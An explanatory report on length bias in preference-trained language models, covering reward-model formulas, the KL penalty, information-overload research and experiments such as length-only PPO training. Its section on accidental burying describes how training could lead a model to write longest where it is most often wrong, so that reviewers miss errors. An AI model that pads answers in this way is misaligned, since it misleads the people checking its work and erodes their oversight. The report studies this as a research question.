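# Length bias and verbosity in language models trained on human preferences: information overload without intent to conceal

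## How preference training works and what information overload means

Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers more than their content warrants. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make them useful, developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better. People often choose the longer one, and the models that developers build to imitate these judgements often favour it too. A language model trained on such judgements can become verbose, writing more than the reader needs.

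An overlong answer is a nuisance in a chat about recipes. Length matters more when people give a model work that they must then check, such as a program, a contract summary or a month of bookkeeping, because they have limited time to read. To judge whether an AI system can overload people with text without aiming to, we need to know how raters' preference for length could get into a model's habits, and how too much text affects someone who has to make a decision from it.

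### The training recipe

After its initial training on enormous amounts of web text, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Preference training, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), closes much of that gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the version they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

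First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers that the models had written. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that predicts how much the contractors would like the answer. In the last step, the SFT model was trained further on about 31,000 prompts. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise its scores. No person supplies labels in this step, so the policy's only feedback is the reward model's scores, which reflect whatever that model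 learned from the contractors, good or bad.

Developers can repeat the last two steps, with fresh comparisons of the newest policy's answers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. They also listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining faults. The procedure dates from 2022, and companies rarely describe the training of their current models in this much detail.

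### From choices to scores

People who compare answers disagree, even when they know the task well. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained an earlier OpenAI model to summarise Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. A reward model therefore predicts how likely a person is to choose one answer over the other. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in preference training, also used. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores R(A) and R(B):

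P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 4.48 / 6.13, a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73%, since only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If A leads by one point and the rater picks B, the error that training minimizes is about four times as large as when the rater picks A.

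Through the same formula, raters' preference for longer answers affects the reward model's scores. Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. To fit these choices, a reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.4 higher, since that gap corresponds to 60% in the formula. Nobody in this example set out to reward length. Some raters may have taken it as a sign of thoroughness, which is often a fair guess, since longer answers do tend to contain more.

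The raters chose the shorter answer 40 times in 100, but the reward model adds 0.4 to the longer answer's score every time. A policy that learns to write the longer version gets that bonus on every answer.

### The leash

Left to chase the score alone, a policy can drift into strange text on which the reward model's numbers mean little. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper on the method from 2019, dealt with this by adding a penalty "to keep π from moving too far from ρ", where π is the policy and ρ the model it started from. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues wrote out the resulting reward for an answer y to a prompt x. With λ for the strength of the penalty, it is:

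R(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x) )

The fraction is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the supervised model. If training has made an answer much more likely, the logarithm is large and reduces the policy's reward. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to keep the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to the text the reward model was trained to score.

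If training reached the exact optimum of the formula, the 0.4 bonus would multiply the odds of the longer answer against the shorter by exp(0.4/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. Singhal and colleagues used a λ of 0.04 as their standard setting, which makes the factor e^10, or about 22,000. A supervised model that wrote one long version for every thousand short ones would then end up writing 22 long versions for every short one. With the penalty tripled to 0.12, as in one of their variants, the factor drops to about 28, and the model would still write the short version about 97% of the time. These figures show how raters' mild preference for length can become a strong habit in the model when the penalty is weak. They don't predict how any particular model will behave, because real training runs usually stop well before the optimum and real reward models score much besides length.

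Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and simpler method, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one while keeping the policy close to its starting point. If raters favour longer answers, the policy can still learn that preference from the pairs.

Neither part of the reward formula measures the reader's time. That time affects the reward only if a rater finds an answer tediously long and marks it down.

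### What too much information does

Economists and management researchers studied that missing cost long before language models existed. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He concluded that recipients bear most of the cost of information. The full cost of a newspaper, for example, includes the time spent reading it. He also concluded that a new computer system or department reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. The blog Conversable Economist reprints both passages in *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015).

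By that rule, an assistant that condenses 200 pages into one helps the reader, but an assistant that answers a yes-or-no question with two pages may not, however good they are.

Information overload occurs when more information makes a reader's decisions worse, because reading and checking it takes more time or attention than the reader has. The standard survey is *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004) by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis. Their earlier working paper, *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (2003), drew on 97 articles from accounting, marketing, management information systems and organisation science. The central finding in that literature, which goes back to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967, is an upside-down U: decisions improve with more information up to a point, then rapidly get worse. They get worse because the person no longer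 works the additional material into the decision and has more trouble setting priorities or recalling what came earlier.

Researchers disagreed about this curve for years. Early marketing experiments, in which shoppers chose among brands with more or less information on each, gave contradictory results, partly because their methods were flawed. Eppler and Mengis nevertheless conclude that the curve was eventually confirmed, and they report wide agreement that a heavy load can make decisions less accurate or slower. Where the peak lies depends on the person, the task and the time allowed, so overload does not begin at a fixed number of pages.

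The definition that Eppler and Mengis call classic is more useful for judging AI output. Under it, people are overloaded when a task requires more processing than they can do, and both amounts can be measured in time. A reviewer with half an hour and a document that takes two hours to verify is overloaded, even if the document takes only twenty minutes to read. Ambiguous, novel or complex information also adds to the load, while concise, consistent information lets people process more.

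Reported symptoms of information overload include less systematic searching, superficial analysis, greater tolerance of error and, in some studies, a false sense of security. These are worrying in anyone who has to check somebody else's work, because they suggest that an overloaded reviewer may skim, feel reasonably well informed, and approve the work rather than send it back. The studies concern managers, auditors and shoppers dealing with material from people and firms, so applying them to text from a language model is an extrapolation, though a fairly small one.

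### Long, verbose, hard to check

Discussions of long-winded assistants tend to conflate length, verbosity and difficulty of checking. Length is usually counted in tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes. Verbosity depends on the reader and the purpose. A thousand words on a drug's side effects may be too many for a patient with a headache but too few for a pharmacist. Difficulty of checking is how much work it takes to find out whether the text is correct.

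A text's length doesn't determine how hard it is to check. A programmer could need a whole afternoon to confirm the eleven-word claim "This function is safe to call from several threads at once", while someone with a spreadsheet can check the total at the bottom of a forty-page list of payments in seconds.

A short answer can also contain unrequested material. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked models questions that have several correct explanations but requested only one kind, such as the economic causes of Rome's fall. When the researchers also supplied documents with the relevant facts, answers were 29.5% shorter on average, and GPT-5's fell from 487 tokens to 237. Yet about half of the lines of explanation in GPT-5's shorter answers were still ones the researchers had not requested, because the model had condensed the unwanted material instead of dropping it. A language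 model did most of the scoring, and it agreed with human annotators on about 83% of the decisions they both made. Kim and Kim did not measure how the extra material affected readers.

Shortening an answer is therefore weak evidence that it has become easier to read. It may even become harder, if the cut removed the explanation the reader needed to follow it.

### Burying on purpose and burying by accident

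In strategic overload, the familiar kind, a party adds material so that the other side will miss a damaging fact. *Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) models a firm that the law requires to disclose its product's unattractive features. The firm can't leave them out, but it can surround them with so much other information that a buyer with limited attention never gets to them.

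The same model includes a less sinister case, in which several firms compete for one buyer's attention. Each adds its own message because doing so is profitable, and past a certain point the buyer ends up knowing less than before. This can happen even if no firm has anything to hide, because each firm gains from being heard and is not charged for the attention it uses up.

Unintended overload from preference training would resemble that second case more than the first. The policy writes at length about everything, whether or not its answers are correct, because long answers scored well in training and so became likely. There need not be a damaging fact to hide or a plan to hide one.

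In principle, the two explanations lead to different patterns of padding. If a model pads its answers to hide something, padding should be more common where there is something to hide, whereas padding caused by a general reward for length should appear in good and bad answers alike. So if a model's correct answers are as padded as its wrong ones, concealment explains very little.

If raters catch errors in short answers but miss them in long ones, correct answers win approval at any length, while wrong answers win it mainly when they are long. Training on that approval can push a model to give its longest answers to the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, without any intent to conceal. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether the definition requires intent. The output would look like a deliberate cover-up, and comparing good answers with bad ones would not show whether the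 model intended to hide its errors or had only learned to write at length. Telling these apart would require knowing what the raters saw during training, how long they had, and which answers they approved.

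## Human raters who chose long answers: summaries and programming questions

When Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's summarising models in 2020, they tried to limit the effect of length. They used only Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, a sentence or two, and aimed for the best possible summary under 48 tokens. The trained models still wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users had, because raters preferred longer summaries within that limit.

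### A sentence or two about a Reddit post

The raters had a fair chance to judge carefully. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. A rater first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. The rater then compared the two summaries, marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed six qualities, generally in order of importance, and conciseness came fifth, so a rater who picked the fuller summary was often doing what the researchers had asked.

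Raters preferred the summaries of the larger trained model, which had 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to the Reddit users' own in about 70% of comparisons. To see how much of this came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a two-way choice, to their comparisons. In outline:

log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = q(A) − q(B) + b · log(length of A / length of B)

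Each source of summaries gets one quality number, q, and b measures how strongly raters lean towards the longer text. If A and B are equally long, the last term is zero, and the other terms give the preference with length held constant. That preference was about 65%, so the trained model kept most of its advantage over the human summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between the trained model and the supervised model of the same size.

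The extra length was modest in absolute terms. On news articles, which the researchers had not trained these models to summarise, the preference-trained model's summaries averaged 175 characters and the supervised model's 127. Raters also did not simply choose the longer summary. When they compared two Reddit summaries from the same model, they chose the longer one only 54% to 57% of the time. The figure was higher for news summaries, at 62%, where two raters agreed with each other only 67% of the time.

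The reward model showed a stronger preference for length than the raters did. The researchers had some raters improve existing summaries and others compare the versions before and after. People preferred the improved version 89% of the time when the edit made the summary longer and 76% when it made it shorter. The larger reward model also favoured 89% of the lengthening edits, but only 66% of the shortening ones (63% in the count reported in the main text). The gap between the two kinds of edit was therefore 13 points for people and at least 23 points for the model.

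In a cruder test, the researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The larger reward model scored the doubled title higher in about 42% of cases, although the repetition added no information. When they optimized a policy too strongly against an earlier reward model, it produced summaries that they described as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies.

### Answers that looked thorough

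A slightly longer summary of a Reddit post takes a few more seconds to read, but a programming answer takes more work to check, and its errors can have real consequences. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the replies sentence by sentence against the site's accepted human answers and other documentation. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, against 214 for the human ones. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but the way people judged the answers is still informative.

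ChatGPT was verbose more often on the questions it answered more accurately, which is not what we would expect if it were padding answers to hide mistakes. On the most viewed questions, 55% of its answers were fully correct and 84% were verbose, while on the least viewed ones 42% were correct and 72% were verbose. Kabir and colleagues did find irrelevant material more often in answers where ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, but there the padding was part of the mistake. For example, when one user asked how public, private and protected access differ in Java, ChatGPT defined encapsulation and inheritance at length without explaining the difference.

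The researchers then recruited 12 programmers, 11 of them students, and gave each 20 minutes with eight of the questions. Every question came with a ChatGPT answer and a human answer in the same format, and ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow. They finished about five questions each, which left about four minutes per question to read two answers, check them and rate them.

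Participants mostly chose well, preferring the human answers 65% of the time and rating them more correct, more concise and more useful. In the 35% of cases where they preferred ChatGPT, 77% of its answers were wrong. This figure can't show that participants were drawn to wrong answers in particular, because ChatGPT was wrong on 62.5% of all the questions and the study produced only 56 pairs of ratings. The more useful result is that participants failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time. This share is called the false positive rate.

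In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 participants said they missed errors because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between knowing a topic and overlooking errors in it, but with only 12 participants they could easily have missed one. Participants often overlooked errors when checking would have required running code or reading long documentation. Some said they liked ChatGPT's answers for their polite, well-structured language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

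These results link participants' preference for thorough-looking text to missed errors, but only loosely to length. The study did not vary length separately from politeness or structure, and participants rated ChatGPT's answers and human answers almost equally comprehensive, at 3.98 and 3.89 on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's longer answers also lost most of the comparisons. A parallel study, *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023), likewise found the human answers better on six measures, including conciseness and correctness.

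### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the tone of answers rather than their length. They put hidden instructions in front of the models' prompts to make some answers cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers and another scored their overall quality. The three researchers then checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate.

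The crowdworkers undercounted factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. Yet they thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, while the researchers' own check found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Because tone and length changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the raters' harsher judgment of the cautious answers.

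Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Factual errors lowered an answer's overall quality score much less than a refusal to answer did, perhaps because raters noticed a refusal at once but had to look for an error. Hosking and colleagues also included answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers rated these as less factual, even though being paired with the wrong question doesn't make an answer false. Their general impression of the answer had influenced a judgement that should have been independent of it.

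The same spillover could lead raters to miss mistakes in a long, well-organised answer. A rater impressed by its apparent effort may mark it as accurate without checking each claim. This is a guess based on an experiment on tone, but it agrees with what Kabir's participants said about themselves.

### What users of newer assistants prefer

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether people like longer answers, and it leans towards shorter ones. *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (2025) reports that users of five AI search systems preferred concise answers with sources. Its researchers work for a company and give only an estimated number of participants, 10,000, so the finding deserves little weight. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people often preferred short answers for simple tasks and wanted complex explanations only when the subject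 required them. In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 people asked Google's Gemini about health topics, and being able to shorten or lengthen its answers increased their sense of control.

These findings needn't contradict the rating studies. Raters are paid to read both answers and never have to act on either, while a user with a question spends their own time reading a long answer.

In comparisons collected for training, the longer answer wins somewhat more often. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested their method on a public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model given only which answer was longer would score the longer one about 0.3 higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute the raters' choices to a disproportionate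 preference for length, but the 58% alone can't show that the preference is disproportionate.

### When length is a fair signal

Someone who picks the longer answer because it contains more of what they asked for isn't biased, and we can't tell from any of the win rates so far how often that was the reason.

In a study of news summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, raters scored the first three sentences of an article above the reference summary that came with it, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The opening sentences were also about 50% longer, and the researchers estimated that at equal length they would have scored only 5.68. By that estimate, length accounted for about four-fifths of the lead. But when the researchers read the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which raters had most strongly favoured the opening sentences, they found that the reference summary had left out a key point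 in 13 and had introduced information that the article didn't contain in 10. They concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable.

The regression also can't separate a preference for length from a preference for fuller content, because its length term captures the effect of everything that comes with length, including a key point that a shorter summary leaves out. The fair measure of the trained model's advantage is 65% if raters liked longer Reddit summaries purely because they were long, and the original 70% if they liked them purely for their fuller content.

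Programming answers support the objection too. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow on 130 questions, and the researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer on 97. They said its answers included as much relevant information as possible and explained it more clearly and concisely. Unlike Kabir and colleagues, they judged none of the answers from either source to be fundamentally wrong. If they were right, the extra relevant detail had little downside.

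Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make the most developed case that length is a proxy for another quality. They had GPT-4 judge different versions of its own answers. An answer lost to the original when it was pasted three times in a row or padded with broad, unrelated details. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues infer that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. However, they measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how much unpredictable content a text contains given the question, and an unrequested detail raises that as readily as a needed one. Their judge was also a language model, and in one example in the paper, people voted for the concise answer while GPT-4 chose the long one.

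Zhao and colleagues' results leave the question open as well. After they removed the relation between length and score from their reward model, it predicted people's choices slightly less well overall. They attribute the small loss to the model no longer using a shortcut. The loss would also occur if length carried some real information about which answer was better, in which case removing the relation entirely goes too far.

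Results on tasks with a right answer also suggest that the preference for long answers is not purely benign. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated conversations in which a model received its instructions bit by bit, and compared longer and shorter replies from the same model to the same underlying instruction. Longer replies were associated with worse performance on five of six tasks. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model in later turns. In that setting, people who preferred longer replies would have tended to choose the worse conversations.

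### Data that would separate the two readings

To tell length bias from a fair preference, researchers need pairs of answers in which length and content vary separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with AI judges. In 50 pairs, one answer expands on the other without adding new facts. In 25 more, one answer is complete and the other is the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favors length picks the longer text in both sets, while one that favors substance picks it only in the second set and is indifferent or slightly prefers the shorter text in the first. Three of the AI judges leaned towards the longer text in both. The same pairs would work with human raters.

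*AudioJudge* (2025) uses a simpler method and looks only at pairs that had been rated as ties, so quality can't easily explain any remaining lean towards the longer answer. A third option is to have raters score whether an answer's length suits the request. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human judgements, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question counts as succinct, and a "yes" that restates the question and explains itself counts as verbose. With these scores, researchers can check whether people choose answers longer than the question called for.

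All three kinds of data measure what people prefer, which may differ from what helps them. To test what helps, researchers could give people short and long versions of the same wrong answer, allow everyone the same few minutes, and count how many accept it. If more people accept the long version, their preference for length makes them less accurate. If fewer do, because the added explanation gives them something to check, the preference is sensible even when it looks like bias in the win rates.

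## Training on length alone: the 2023 experiment

A small preference for longer answers in the training data could change a policy's writing slightly or dominate it, depending on what else the reward model has learned. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 on models small enough for a university group to train. They first estimated how much of the usual gain from preference training came from longer answers. Then they discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for length. These models beat the supervised model about as often as models trained with the reward model did.

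### Three sources of preferences

The researchers started from Meta's LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used three public preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two paragraph-length answers to an open-ended question. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer treated as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 short exchanges with an assistant, and its preferences don't come from human judgments. A language model wrote both replies, and the one written with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the worse one.

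For each collection, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and ran PPO against it. Each finished model answered 500 questions it had not seen in training, and a panel of 12 simulated annotators picked the better of two models' answers. The annotators ran on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models. The panel came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that found its choices corresponded well with people's.

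The average answer became longer on all three datasets, rising from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack average would probably have risen further, but the software cut answers off at about that length.

Two of the WebGPT answers printed in the paper illustrate what the extra tokens contained. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the supervised model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model's answer was seven sentences long and mostly padding. It brought in pain, safety and medical conditions, and ended by calling the matter mostly one of choice and comfort, which fits badly with its opening point about muscle control. Asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the supervised model wrongly picked paper and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly picked iron and aluminium nails, then spent a paragraph on the other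 options.

### How much of the gain was length

A reward model's average score can rise after training because the policy writes better answers of the same length, or because it writes longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores only within a bucket. The average of those differences is the non-length reward gain, which the paper also calls the weighted reward gain:

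non-length gain = sum over buckets of (share of all answers in the bucket) × (average score after PPO − average score before)

In an invented example, short answers score 0 on average and long ones score 1. Before training, 90% of answers are short, so the overall average is 0.1. After training, only 10% are short, and both short and long answers score 0.02 higher on average than before, so the overall average is 0.92. Of the total gain of 0.82, only 0.02 comes from higher scores at a given length. The other 0.80 comes from a larger share of the answers being long.

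On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward by 0.82, and 0.02 of that, about 2%, was not explained by longer answers. The share not explained by length was 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. When answers were grouped into buckets by length, in many cases an answer two buckets longer gained more reward than PPO added within a bucket.

Singhal and colleagues give two reasons for Stack's higher non-length share. Its answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more, and technical questions probably call for qualities other than length. The Stack figure is the least certain of the three. The average scores listed elsewhere in the paper imply a total gain of 0.69 on Stack, not 0.89, which would raise the non-length share to about 70%. The same substitution on WebGPT raises its share from 2% to 3%.

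Like the regression on the Reddit summaries, this method attributes to length any gain that comes from extra facts in the longer answers. The added text may therefore be useful even when the non-length share is low.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

For their most striking test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens in an answer y:

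R*(y) = 1 − | length(y) / N − 1 |

The reward depends only on how close an answer's length is to a target of N tokens, regardless of whether the answer is true or even on topic. An answer of exactly N tokens earns 1, and the reward falls linearly as the answer gets shorter or longer. N was 156 on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 200 on Stack, so on WebGPT answers of 78 and 234 tokens both earn 0.5. Only the KL penalty, which the researchers kept at its usual strength, held the policy to sensible text.

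The 2023 experiment also included length-only training with no KL penalty, and a method with no further training. In the second method, the supervised model wrote eight answers to each question and only the longest was kept. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and, after the slash, how often the simulated annotators preferred each method's answers over the supervised model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
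|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO with a reward model | 230 / 58% | 257 / 58% | 94 / 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 / 56% | 252 / 59% | 98 / 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167 / 53% | 248 / 58% | 163 / 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141 / 48% | 249 / 57% | 117 / 52% |

The win rates of length-only and standard training were within one or two points of each other on every dataset. With 500 questions, a win rate is uncertain by about four points either way, so these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. On WebGPT, length-only training added only 18 tokens per answer, while standard PPO added 130.

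When annotators compared the length-only model directly with the one trained on a reward model, the length-only model won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, close to a draw. On Stack it won only 43% of the time, a statistically significant loss. So the Stack reward model improved the policy in a way that training on length did not, although both models beat the supervised one equally often.

In the Stack run, the supervised model's answers already averaged 203 tokens, almost exactly the target of 200, so the formula gave little reason to lengthen them. They still grew to an average of 252 tokens, and the reason isn't clear from the published numbers.

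### Why it beat the longest of eight

On WebGPT and RLCD, length-only training won 56% and 64% of comparisons with the supervised model. Keeping the longest of eight answers produced longer text than length-only training on both datasets but won only 48% and 52%, no better than chance, which suggests that the annotators did not simply like longer text. On Stack, the two methods gave answers of almost equal length and did almost equally well.

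Singhal and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may itself improve answers, but they did not test how. One plausible explanation is that the longest of eight samples is often long by accident, because the model repeated itself or went off topic. PPO makes small changes across thousands of questions, so it mainly strengthens ways of lengthening answers that work for most of them, such as giving a second reason or an example. The target length also penalizes very long answers, while picking the longest sample has no such limit.

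The KL penalty seems to have mattered too. Without it, RLCD answers averaged 163 tokens, well past the target, and their win rate fell from 64% to 51%. The gains came from modestly longer answers that the supervised model might have written anyway.

### How a mild imbalance became a strong correlation

The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the WebGPT imbalance corresponds to a bonus of only about 0.23 for the longer answer. Yet when Singhal and colleagues used the trained reward models to score sets of eight generated answers, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

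Part of this jump exists because the two numbers measure different things. The 55.7% is a frequency, while a correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, regardless of how steeply. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus per token would show a perfect correlation of 1, so a high correlation suggests that the model has learned little else that would make its scores vary independently of length.

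To see what the reward models were learning, the researchers trained them for five passes through the data. For each pair of answers, they recorded how much higher the model scored the preferred answer, and averaged this margin over the last four passes. The average was close to zero for most pairs, which means the model barely distinguished the two answers. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average margin and counted how often the longer answer was preferred in each group.

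When the reward model was confidently right, the longer answer had almost always won. Most of its confident mistakes were pairs where it scored the longer answer above the shorter one that had won. So the model was confident mostly about pairs it could decide by length, and the rest of the data had little influence on its scores.

This would also explain why WebGPT had the strongest correlation between reward score and length, despite having the mildest length imbalance. Its reward model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, not much better than the 55.7% it would have got by always choosing the longer one. The Stack and RLCD models reached 70% and 80%, and their scores followed length less closely. The human preferences in WebGPT were apparently hard to predict, and length was the easiest pattern to find in them.

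PPO then trained the language model to produce answers the reward model scored highly. Where the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, answers became more than twice as long. Answers also grew longer when Singhal and colleagues used DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, on the same three collections. They rose to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

However, a reward model trained on preferences for harmless answers favored shorter ones. Its scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. A short refusal is usually harmless, so brevity was an easy way to predict preferences in that data.

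### Keeping answers short

The researchers first tried to restrain PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, subtracted reward for long answers, replaced answers above a length limit before the policy could learn from them, and rescaled the reward to keep its size steady during training. In every case the answers were still longer than the supervised model's and scored lower with the reward model than standard PPO's. The length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack, and the length limit did the same on Stack and RLCD, so those runs failed.

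On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and annotators preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra 100 or so tokens made no measurable difference to them. But on RLCD, rescaled answers averaging 82 tokens won only 41% of comparisons with standard answers averaging 94, so the extra length there either contained something useful or appealed to the annotators.

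Changing the preference data worked better, at least on Stack. The researchers removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. The new Stack reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Its accuracy at predicting upvotes also fell, from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than even the supervised model, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time.

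With the same balancing, the WebGPT reward model reached only 52.6% accuracy, barely above chance, and the researchers did not use it for PPO. Balancing also discards data, which would do the most harm in the smallest dataset. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy's answers lost to the standard ones.

Another method added artificial pairs in which the rejected answer to a question was preferred to a good answer to an unrelated question, to teach the reward model that relevance matters more than style. This reduced the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The Stack policy won 58% of comparisons with standard PPO, but its answers still averaged 256 tokens. On RLCD the correlation fell to 0.43, but answers averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO. A policy can therefore write longer answers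 even when its reward model's scores correlate less with length on a fixed set of answers. Later debiasing methods have had the same problem.

### What AI annotators can't settle

The length-only result depends on simulated annotators, and language models used as judges are often biased toward longer text. If these annotators shared the reward models' length bias, they would favor the answers from length-only training for their length rather than their quality. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that the longer answers may really have been more informative and useful.

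The results show that the panel did not simply pick the longer answer. If it had, it would have favoured the longest of eight answers on WebGPT, the 230-token answers over the 128-token ones, and standard PPO over the balanced Stack policy, and it did none of these. Everything in the table is still compatible with a milder bias, in which length matters when two answers are otherwise close, but measuring the size of that bias would have required human judges.

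The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter base model, public preference data and a broad goal of helpfulness. Companies that collect preferences at large scale over many rounds may not face the same problem. To test the effect of model size, the researchers trained reward models on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and accuracy improved only slightly.

### A parallel study with human judges

Shen, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University reached similar conclusions in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), using Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used an ordinary reward model to score 4,000 answers from a supervised model and found that longer answers tended to score higher. PPO lengthened the answers of all three 7-billion-parameter models they tried. The average length rose from 502 to 513 for one based on BLOOMZ, from 468 to 503 for one based on LLaMA,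 and from 513 to 689 for one based on Alpaca, a LLaMA variant.

Their reward-length correlations ranged from about 0.18 to 0.39, well below those of Singhal and colleagues. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because one was calculated from sets of eight generated answers and the other from a whole evaluation set. The Alpaca model had the weakest correlation but its answers grew the most, so a weak correlation doesn't guarantee that answers will grow only slightly.

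To reduce length bias, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together and multiplied their outputs, a technique called product of experts. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the other had 560 million. The smaller one learned faster, and random noise was added to its input so that it could pick up little except crude features such as length. Once the small model accounted for length, training put less pressure on the large one to learn it. The researchers then discarded the small model and ran PPO with the large one alone. Alpaca's answers averaged 586 tokens instead of 689. Human evaluators preferred the new method's answers to ordinary PPO's about 57% of the time, with ties counted as half, although they judged only a limited sample.

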